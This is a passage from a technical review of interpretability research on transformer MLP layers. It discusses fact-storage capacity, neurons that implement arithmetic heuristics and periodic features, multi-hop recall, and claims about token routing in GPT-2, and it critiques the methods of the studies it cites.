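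Both figures are averages over all of a model's parameters, and MLP layers may hold less than half of what a model memorises. In the smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested, about 8,400 of the 80,400 parameters are in the MLP layer. At 16 bits each, those 8,400 could hold at most 134,000 bits, but the model memorised about 316,000. More than half of the information must therefore have depended on other parameters, most of which are token embeddings. This model is far from typical, because MLP layers hold a much larger share of the parameters in big models.

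### Capacity does not reveal the form of storage

In both studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Storing $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers takes $F\log_2 F$ bits, so the Hebbian construction's capacity grows at the same rate. Garcia and colleagues present it as a theoretical explanation of trained models' capacity. The construction shows that a transformer block can reach this rate, but not that trained MLP layers store facts in the same form.

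Very different designs can store the same facts, so correct answers alone can't show which one an MLP uses. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues) describes an earlier construction with the same growth rate, in which the MLP converts each key into a short code and then expands the code into the answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns three neurons to every possible pair of subject and answer. One of the three responds to the subject together with the relation and writes the answer. This design needs many more neurons, but it is closer to the idea of a neuron for each fact than the Hebbian construction, which spreads every fact over all the neurons.

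The measured capacity isn't specific to MLP layers either, since Allen-Zhu and Li found the same rate in models that had none.

*MLPs are Hebbians* also contains a theorem that appears to close the gap. It states that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of examples $x_1,\dots,x_F$ and the MLP's own outputs for them, once the similarity measure corrects for correlations between neurons. The proof takes one line. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ and has an inverse, then

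$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathrm{MLP}(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)=B\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)=\mathrm{MLP}(z)$$

But this holds for any examples that satisfy the condition on $\Sigma$, whether or not the model saw them in training. It also holds for an MLP with random weights or one that does arithmetic. The theorem shows that we can always describe an MLP as a memory, but it can't show that training stored a particular list of facts.

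Some evidence suggests that trained layers differ from the basic construction. Layers trained by gradient descent need several times fewer parameters than even the fitted version, so they must use a more efficient arrangement. With random reading weights, every neuron contributes a little to most facts, so suppressing one should slightly affect many subjects. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found neurons whose suppression mainly damaged facts about one person.

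Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only constructed MLPs in a one-layer transformer. They leave open how pretrained models store facts, and whether their theory could help researchers read those facts from the weights.

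## Do MLP layers compute answers or look them up?

Correct answers to small sums can't show whether MLP layers compute the answers or look them up, because a model has room to store them all. No model could store every possible sum, but the ones researchers test are small. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, and storing each total takes about 10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, a complete table would take 2.5 million parameters, while one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million. To learn the table, a model would need training text that repeats each sum many times. Better evidence comes from what the neurons respond to and from the errors the model makes when researchers remove them.

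### Neurons that follow numerical rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons responsible for arithmetic in four models, including Llama 3 8B. Their prompts had the form "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token. They patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how the probabilities of both answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the upper half of the model produce the answer. A linear classifier could reliably read the answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

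Patching neurons one at a time showed that few of them matter. The 200 most influential neurons in each of these upper layers, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. For each operation, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

To find out what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation for many pairs of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value vector promotes the tokens for those numbers. Others respond to even numbers, or to numbers within some range. The researchers call such rules heuristics. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write features for later layers to use, instead of promoting answers directly.

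One heuristic leaves many answers open, but several together can single out one. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =" and each adds 1 to the score of every number it promotes. The neuron for 150 to 180 is real, and the other two are hypothetical:

| Numbers promoted | Score for 148 | Score for 158 | Score for 168 | Score for 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 140 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
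| Ending in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No number except 158 receives a contribution from all three neurons.

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to types of heuristic by comparing the prompts that most activated a neuron with the prompts that fit the heuristic. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. These labels are less informative than the ablations because the researchers drew up the list of types after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that it may reflect human ideas of what a rule looks like.

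Setting all the neurons of one heuristic type to zero lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that heuristic by 29 points on average, from 95%, and generally lowered it less on other prompts. Some accuracy remained partly because some neurons fail to activate on inputs that fit their rule, and partly because each answer depends on several heuristics. When Nikankin and colleagues instead removed neurons from all the heuristics that fit a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

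The heuristics also help explain the models' mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. The model evidently had rules for these inputs, but the rules did not promote the right number strongly enough.

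A model might start by memorising sums and develop rules later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. At the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, 23,000 steps into the 143,000-step run, removing the matching heuristic neurons already caused a large drop in accuracy. On average across checkpoints, neurons that kept the same heuristic until the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The model therefore seems to have built up its rules gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier table of memorised sums.

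### How periodic features can add

Some rules, such as "ends in 8", apply to numbers at regular intervals. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a model that first approximates a sum, often to within 10, and then works out the exact answer's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. MLP layers mainly supplied the approximate size, and attention layers mainly supplied the remainders. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the model had extra training on arithmetic, and argue that periodic features are only part of a larger set of heuristics.

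A periodic feature with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as a point on a circle, at the angle

$$\theta_T(n)=360^\circ\times\frac{n}{T}$$

To add two numbers, we add their angles and ignore full turns. For 18 + 4 = 22, six periods give these results:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
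| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | Last digit is 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 more than a multiple of 20 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 more than a multiple of 50 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 more than a multiple of 100 |

The period-100 circle alone would be enough to identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it and easy to confuse. Neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

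The model represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which do not simply add up. It needs products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For period 10, $\alpha$ is 288° and $\beta$ is 144°. The cosine of the sum is 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × 0.59 = 0.31, and the sine is (−0.95) × (−0.81) + 0.31 × 0.59 = 0.95. These are the coordinates of the point at 72°, so the last digit is 2. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so in an idealised layer four neurons could compute the four products.

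### Neurons that add months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a looser version of this scheme in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested sums of numbers up to 100 and questions about weekdays, months and 24-hour times, such as "what month is six months after August?" They used a training procedure to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the starting point, the offset or the answer. A subspace carries the month, for example, if swapping its contents between two prompts makes the model answer as if the month had changed.

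Just before the MLP layer in block 18, swapping the starting point or the offset in the weekday, month and hour questions succeeded over 95% of the time. Just after it, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked instead. This MLP layer evidently combines the starting point and the offset.

They then selected the neurons in the layer whose value vectors lay largely within the answer subspace. Using a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28 such neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons selected for the other tasks were among these 28, except for one in the hours task.

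The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron also writes to directions that represent a circle with the same period. For the prompt "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues scaled the value vectors in each group by their activations and added them up, and the total pointed towards the angle for 22.

In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the offset, much as in the idealised layer. In one neuron with period 5, the gate reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the other reading to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. For ordinary sums, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the formula describes that task less well.

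The table shows the model's accuracy when Feucht and colleagues set different neurons in layer 18 to zero. The offsets are at most one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other neurons must also help. When only the 28 remained, most errors on sums occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

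The errors that appear after an ablation also help distinguish computation from lookup. Two of the neurons have period 2 and separate odd sums from even ones. Removing only these two shifted probability from the correct answer to the numbers on either side of it, as we would expect if the model had lost its information about parity. We would have no reason to expect this shift from deleting an entry in a lookup table.

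### A sum that never appears in the answer

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by first working out 6 + 8 = 14, rather than by directly recalling February. When they patched the contents of the answer subspace from the August prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Such patches produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

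The reverse patch also worked. Patching the contents from "6+8=" into a prompt about months tended to make the model answer "February". Across the weekday, month and hour tasks, at least 40% of such patches gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. A memorised link from "six months after August" to "February" would not produce these predicted changes.

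Converting 14 into February may be closer to a lookup. The model can give the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", but patching showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63% of these errors. It also failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24, even though questions about weekdays, months and hours require an equivalent step. This suggests that the model learned the conversion for particular words and not as a general operation, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

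They also tried to control the answer by setting the periodic features directly to the values for another sum. On average this moved the answer to the chosen target, but they had to amplify the features tenfold, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The periodic features in layer 18 may not determine the answer by themselves. The findings come from a single model, so it is unknown how many other models reuse their addition neurons this way.

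### Sums in words and code

A model can solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 97% of 2,520 multiplications when written as Python code, 75% when written in symbols and 65% when written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* lists the influential neurons for each form in three Llama 3 models. The lists for the three forms agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and agreed less as they grew longer.

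The researchers left the shared neurons intact and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the upper MLP layers with their averages. The shared neurons alone preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction in every form. Removing them lowered performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons. Feucht and colleagues found something similar with rephrased questions. Zeroing the 28 neurons they studied lowered accuracy on one rephrased weekday question from 95% to 50%.

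The shared neurons did not always follow the same rules. In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms, but the average across the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was more common, and well above what randomly shuffled labels produced.

In a further experiment, the researchers took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations instead corrected almost none. They conclude that the model fails because the same neurons activate differently, not because it uses different neurons.

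The transfer is weaker evidence for this than its success rate suggests. The successful run has already produced the correct answer, and many of the copied neurons write answer tokens, so the patch may just deliver the answer. Patching in activations from a problem with different numbers would help test this. If the model then gave that problem's answer, the neurons would be carrying a finished result. The paper describes such a control but does not discuss its outcome.

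### Is a set of heuristics computation or storage?

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as a combination of many memorised rules, which they place between an algorithm and memorisation. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 fits the key-value description, because it responds to a pattern and promotes a fixed list of numbers. But about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 have a result in that range, and the neuron can't store a separate answer for each. Its input must also already contain information about both numbers, since neither number alone determines whether the result is in the range.

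So the weights store a set of rules, and the model computes an answer by applying several of them to one input. The ablation results fit the processing account better than the storage account. Removing a heuristic damages the whole class of problems it covers, and removing the 28 neurons in layer 18 damages four different tasks. If each neuron stored particular sums, removing it should damage only those sums.

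Testing performance on unseen problems would be more direct, but none of these studies separated problems that appeared in the training text from those that did not, so a high score on small sums is weak evidence of computation. Questions such as "twenty months after October" are probably rare in ordinary text, and the correct intermediate sums for many of them suggest that addition extends beyond memorised examples.

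That extension is imperfect. Llama's accuracy on months falls from 81% for offsets of up to 12 months to 65% for offsets of 13 to 24, whereas an exact procedure would work equally well on both. So the heuristics generalise further than a lookup table would, but less reliably than an exact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently, since the procedures people use for long addition depend on separating the digits.

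### From a city to its state to its capital

Some questions combine two facts. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could use a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could retrieve "Texas" and use that to find the capital. Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions of this type in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same attribution method as in their work on verb agreement.

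For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched those that earlier research had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4:

| Group | Number of neurons | Did steering change the top prediction? |
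|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. We would expect this if the model represents the state separately and then uses it to choose the city. A direct association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain why the answer remained a capital while the state changed.

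The group labels make the circuit look tidier than it is. In the "Dallas" group, one neuron mainly responds to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un". These few neurons therefore can't by themselves contain the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and the remaining 234 must supply some of the detail. The researchers also chose a separate steering factor for each group on this one question, so the experiment shows that the steps can be controlled but doesn't measure how reliably.

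They tested one layer 23 neuron on all 50 questions. Its description is the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. For most of the questions, scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could make the model's top prediction the state instead of the capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin". Since the neuron affects questions about many states, it resembles the relation neurons in Llama 2 and can't be storing one particular capital.

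The circuit combines lookup and computation. The steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin both depend on associations the model learned in training, because no rule would let it work out a state's capital. The model computes by using the result of the first lookup as the input to the second. The experiments support this order of steps, but they do not show which weights contain the two associations.

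### Can recall be separated from reasoning?

If recall and reasoning depend on different weights, we should be able to damage one ability and spare the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studies this using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. It averages the curvature over many texts using an approximation called K-FAC, which emphasises directions that matter consistently across them.

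To see why averaging helps, suppose that one direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the direction that matters a lot for a single text ranks below the one that all texts share. Low average curvature can therefore be a sign of memorised content. In one of the paper's examples, editing the weights according to average curvature improved the model's reasoning about the Boolean expression "False or not (True) and False".

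Low average curvature shows that few inputs depend strongly on a direction, but it doesn't establish that the direction stores content, because weights for a rarely used calculation would also have low curvature. Arithmetic is a possible example, since it may rely on small groups of neurons that ordinary text seldom needs. Removing low-curvature weights could therefore damage computation as well as memory.

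Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate components by comparing activations on two kinds of prompt. The recall prompts included "What is the capital of France?" The reasoning prompts included puzzles in which the model had to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified layers, attention heads and MLP neurons that were more active on one kind of prompt, then disabled them:

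| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this pattern from partly separate mechanisms, but the experiment used only 30 prompts of each kind. If the changes are in percentage points, a 15% drop is four or five questions. Some of the reasoning prompts were also easy to answer from memory. In one, the model had to name the continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe.

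The paper's evidence about where recall and reasoning reside is inconsistent. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning. But the only layers that stayed specialised for reasoning across different subsets of the prompts were 1, 2 and 18, while those that stayed specialised for recall included 17, 19 and 25. They also claim in the abstract that the same pattern holds for three model families, but they describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

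*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for a difference in depth between recall and reasoning. Song, Wang and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Retrieval in Llama depended mostly on the first few layers, while removing middle and deep layers hurt performance on mathematical word problems in both models. But they removed whole layers, including attention, and Fartale and colleagues disabled attention heads and MLP neurons together, so neither experiment can show whether MLP layers themselves divide into parts for recall and parts for reasoning.

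## Do MLP layers route tokens to different processing?

Any neuron with a threshold contributes to some tokens and not to others, so in a weak sense every MLP layer routes. The routing account claims more, namely that some neurons determine which treatment a token receives. Researchers use the word for three arrangements, which need different evidence:

| Arrangement | How it works | What would establish it |
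|---|---|---|
| A switch inside a neuron | One reading of the input scales or blocks that neuron's own contribution | The neuron's weights and activations |
| A predictive pattern | Certain neurons tend to be active when the layer treats a token in a certain way | Measurements on many tokens |
| A router | One component selects which other components act on the token | An intervention on that component that changes the selection |

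### The switch inside a gated neuron

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, $a_i=\sigma(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$, and adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the directions of the gate vector $g_i$, the other reading vector $u_i$ and the value vector $v_i$ for the neurons of 12 models. The neuron can strengthen a direction already in the residual stream if $u_i$ and $v_i$ point the same way, and weaken it if they point opposite ways.

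In one of their examples, $u_i$ and $v_i$ both represent "review" as the next word, and $g_i$ represents the expectation of a verb. Most of the 12 models use a nonlinearity called Swish, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid. With some illustrative readings, the neuron would behave as follows:

| Gate reading (verb expected) | Gate factor after Swish | "Review" reading is +1 | "Review" reading is −1 |
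|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | Adds 2.86 × "review" | Subtracts 2.86 × "review" |
| −1 | −0.27 | Subtracts 0.27 × "review" | Adds 0.27 × "review" |
| −5 | −0.03 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The neuron amplifies the model's existing prediction about "review" when the model predicts a verb, and does nothing when the model clearly does not. In intermediate cases, it slightly weakens that prediction.

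In all 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they read, and those in the last layers tended to weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the strengthening neurons help enrich a subject's representation during factual recall. They also describe many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, so that the neuron checks for it twice. The classification uses only weights, so it describes what a neuron would do with a given input but not how often that input occurs.

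The gate also does more than switch a neuron on or off. Swish is nearly linear for large positive readings, so doubling such a reading roughly doubles the neuron's output. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed large positive gate values in trained models of two sizes, and their performance fell. Models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high readings learned about as well as those with Swish. Models can therefore learn without large gate values, but those trained with them come to depend on them.

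All the neurons in an MLP layer receive the same vector in parallel, and each gate controls only its own neuron. A claim about routing within a single layer therefore can't mean that one neuron turns another on or off, because a neuron can influence only later computation.

### Polynomials that fail to fit

Balogh arrived at the routing account by asking whether the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small compute smooth functions. For each layer, Balogh fitted the best linear map from inputs to outputs and kept what the map missed:

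$$\delta(x)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)-(Wx+b)$$

The length of $\delta$ measures how much a token depends on the layer's nonlinearity. Balogh tried to predict $\delta$ from 50 summary dimensions of the input, using polynomials of degree 2 to 7 fitted to the 10% of tokens with the largest $\delta$. On held-out tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variation in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11, the last layer. Dividing the layer 9 tokens into clusters and fitting a separate polynomial to each did not help. The fit was better only for paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variation.

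Balogh infers from the failure to fit polynomials that the layer makes discrete decisions instead of following a smooth curve, but this is weak evidence. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms, while the experiment had about 10,000 suitable tokens, so even a smooth function might have been too hard to fit. Polynomials also did better in layer 11 than in layer 9, even though Balogh finds the clearest switching in layer 11.

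### Seven common neurons and a rare one

The evidence for routing comes from neurons in layer 11. Balogh counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.1, and compared the 25% of tokens with the smallest $\delta$ to the 5% with the largest. Neuron N2123 was active on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Seven other neurons showed the reverse pattern, each active on 75% to 99% of the first group and 16% to 26% of the second. Balogh calls these seven "consensus" neurons and N2123 an "exception handler".

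Balogh then sorted 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many consensus neurons were active, and measured the effect of setting the whole layer's output to zero:

| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | N2123 active | Average length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
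| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The rise in perplexity shrinks with every additional active neuron, including at the levels the table omits. In Balogh's interpretation, the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons largely cancel when the seven are active, and the token passes through with little change. When the seven are inactive, the layer makes a large and specific correction.

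The ablation shows that the count predicts how much the layer matters for a token. Because Balogh removed the whole layer in every case, we can't tell whether the seven neurons or N2123 cause this. The neurons could just be responding to properties of the tokens for which the layer produces a large output.

### How exclusive are the neurons?

Balogh reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron. The measure takes the tokens on which at least one of the two neurons is active and asks on what share of them only one is. This share is high for any pair in which one neuron is rare and the other common. N2123 was active on 11.3% of tokens and the consensus neuron N2 on 78.3%. If they were independent, we would expect:

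$$\text{both active}=0.113\times0.783=0.0885$$

$$\text{at least one active}=0.113+0.783-0.0885=0.8075$$

$$\text{exclusivity}=1-\frac{0.0885}{0.8075}\approx 0.89$$

The observed figure was 95.7%, so most of the exclusivity follows from the firing rates alone. The two neurons were still active together less often than expected by chance, on 18,259 tokens rather than about 44,200. N2 was active on 78% of all tokens and on about 32% of the exceptional tokens that activated N2123, so Balogh's description of "a hard IF/ELSE" is too strong.

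A comparison with random neurons gives better support. Balogh drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven often-active neurons and one rarely active one. Exclusivity was higher in 220 of these groups than in the real one, but the rare neuron's firing rate never changed as much with the number of active common neurons. The largest change was 53.5 percentage points, against 94.3 for N2123, the rare neuron in the real group. An untrained GPT-2 Small showed no such gradient. However, the comparison favours the real neurons, because Balogh picked them from 3,072 for their contrasting activity and did not select the random ones this way. A fairer control would apply the same selection to both.

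The evidence that the decision is binary is weaker. Balogh trained classifiers to recognise the quarter of tokens with the largest $\delta$ from the activity of eight neurons, most of them different from the eight above. Accuracy was 79.2% using only whether each neuron was on or off, and 78.8% using the exact activations. But always guessing "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time, so neither version extracted much information that binarising could have lost. The exact activations were better at predicting the length of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variation, compared with 22% for the on/off values.

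### An indicator rather than a switch

When Balogh set N2123 to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus. Forcing the neuron on for tokens with full consensus also had no measurable effect. Balogh accepts that N2123 is diagnostic rather than causal, and compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote. We would expect this from the architecture. The other neurons in layer 11 receive the same input in parallel, so N2123 can't trigger their computation, and there is no later layer to respond to it.

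*Darkness Visible*, also by Balogh, goes further and presents the layer as a readable program. It sorts N2123 and 19 other neurons into three groups, according to how often they are active when N2123 is strongly active:

| Group | Neurons | Proposed function | Share of output length in exceptional cases | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Promote common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
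| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | | | +2.1% |

Removing the entire layer raised perplexity by 16.9% in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, so the 20 neurons account for only a small part of the layer's effect. Most of the effect comes from about 3,000 other neurons that *Darkness Visible* leaves uninterpreted. The table doesn't include the seven consensus neurons. Removing them would test more directly whether they route tokens to different processing.

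*Darkness Visible* also reports that the value vector of N2123 has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average value vector of the consensus neurons, so both push the prediction towards much the same words. This similarity would be surprising if the neurons selected between two routes with different kinds of processing, although the rest of the layer could still process the tokens differently.

The preprint also tested whether N2123 signals trouble with sentence structure. It compared 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". The neuron responded similarly to both versions. Balogh concludes that it reflects uncertainty about the next word rather than the grammar, though a test of 15 pairs could have missed a small effect.

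### Two preprints that disagree on the details

The two preprints report different firing rates for N2123:

| Definition of "active" | Balogh, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| Output above 0.1 | 11.3% | |
| Absolute value of output above 0.1 | | 70.9% |
| Output above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

*Darkness Visible* also counts negative outputs because it takes the absolute value, which explains some of the difference. But GELU never goes below about −0.17, so the large cluster of weak activations that *Darkness Visible* describes around 0.3 must be positive and should have passed the other preprint's threshold too. The rates at the threshold of 1.0 also differ by almost a factor of two, even though the definition is the same and both samples come from the same collection of Wikipedia text.

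Other results also conflict. In *Darkness Visible*, most of the consensus neurons are active at 0.96 to 1.01 times their usual rate when N2123 is active, so there is almost no mutual exclusivity. The looser definition of "active" may have hidden it. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes the tokens without consensus as mainly function words such as "a" and "the". *Darkness Visible* finds that function words mostly have full consensus, and that consensus is absent at paragraph breaks and rare word fragments. The neurons' labels differ too, with N2460 labeled "content words" in one preprint but responding to words such as "an", "into" and "per" in the other.

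A further disagreement is only apparent. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* finds that removing the layer at full consensus raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer helps. *Darkness Visible* finds that the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token there by 2 percentage points, and calls its intervention counterproductive. Both can be true because perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability, which makes it sensitive to proportional changes in small ones. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have these probabilities:

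| | First token | Second token | Mean probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the MLP | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.420 | 5.6 |
| Without the MLP | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.445 | 6.2 |

The layer lowers the probability of the first token, which the model already predicted well, and raises that of the second, which it predicted poorly. Removing the layer raises the mean probability by 2.5 points, because the first token gains more than the second loses. It also raises perplexity by 11%, because the second token loses a quarter of its probability.

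Perplexity is the better measure of whether the layer helps, because it is calculated from the loss the model was trained to minimise. Accuracy also improved with the layer. At full consensus, the layer made the correct token the top prediction in 7,674 cases and displaced it from the top in 3,530. *Darkness Visible* suggests skipping the layer for these tokens to save time and improve predictions, but the perplexity results indicate that skipping it would make predictions worse.

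### Earlier layers and larger models

Balogh repeated the search in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and describes three phases. In layers 1 to 3, a single "gateway" neuron appears in most of the activity patterns typical of tokens that need a small correction. Layers 4 to 6 show no such organisation. From layer 7 onwards, every layer has a neuron resembling N2123. Layer 7 also has one consensus neuron, layers 8 and 10 have three each, layer 9 has none and layer 11 has seven. The average length of $\delta$ also grows, from 8 in layer 1 to 44 in layer 11. Layer 0 doesn't fit this progression because it already has a neuron resembling N2123 and one consensus neuron.

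Layer 11 has a gateway neuron too, N2821. When it is the only active neuron among the eight that Balogh examined, the token is usually a word such as "a", "and" or "is". When N2600 is also active, the token tends to be a pronoun such as "he" or "she". These patterns sort tokens by grammar, but Balogh did not test whether changing a pattern changes how the token is processed.

*Darkness Visible* claims that readable routing exists only in the last layer, layer 11. It measures the overlap between two neurons as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The overlap reaches 0.998 among the core neurons of layer 11, while an automatic search found at most 0.38 in any other layer. But the same search found only 0.12 in layer 11, less than in layers 7 to 10, because it missed the neurons that Balogh already knew about. The contrast between layer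 11 and the others may therefore come from comparing known neurons with neurons found by the search.

The pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In a layer of Medium, neuron 2123 was active on about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven neurons were active. In the last layer of Large, its rate rose with the number of active neurons, the opposite of what happens in Small. Balogh suggests limited capacity as the reason, since a layer with only 3,072 neurons may have to make sharp distinctions that a wider layer can make gradually.

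The experiment gives little reason to prefer this explanation. Balogh tested the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small, but neuron numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so Medium and Large may have their own versions of the pattern elsewhere. In Medium, Balogh looked at layer 11 of 24, whereas *Darkness Visible* predicts that the pattern appears in the last layer.

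### Can a simple gate find the tokens that need an MLP?

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time with a fitted linear map in six models of 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured how the loss changed at each token position. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a single layer raised perplexity by 1.6% to 12.3%, but replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%.

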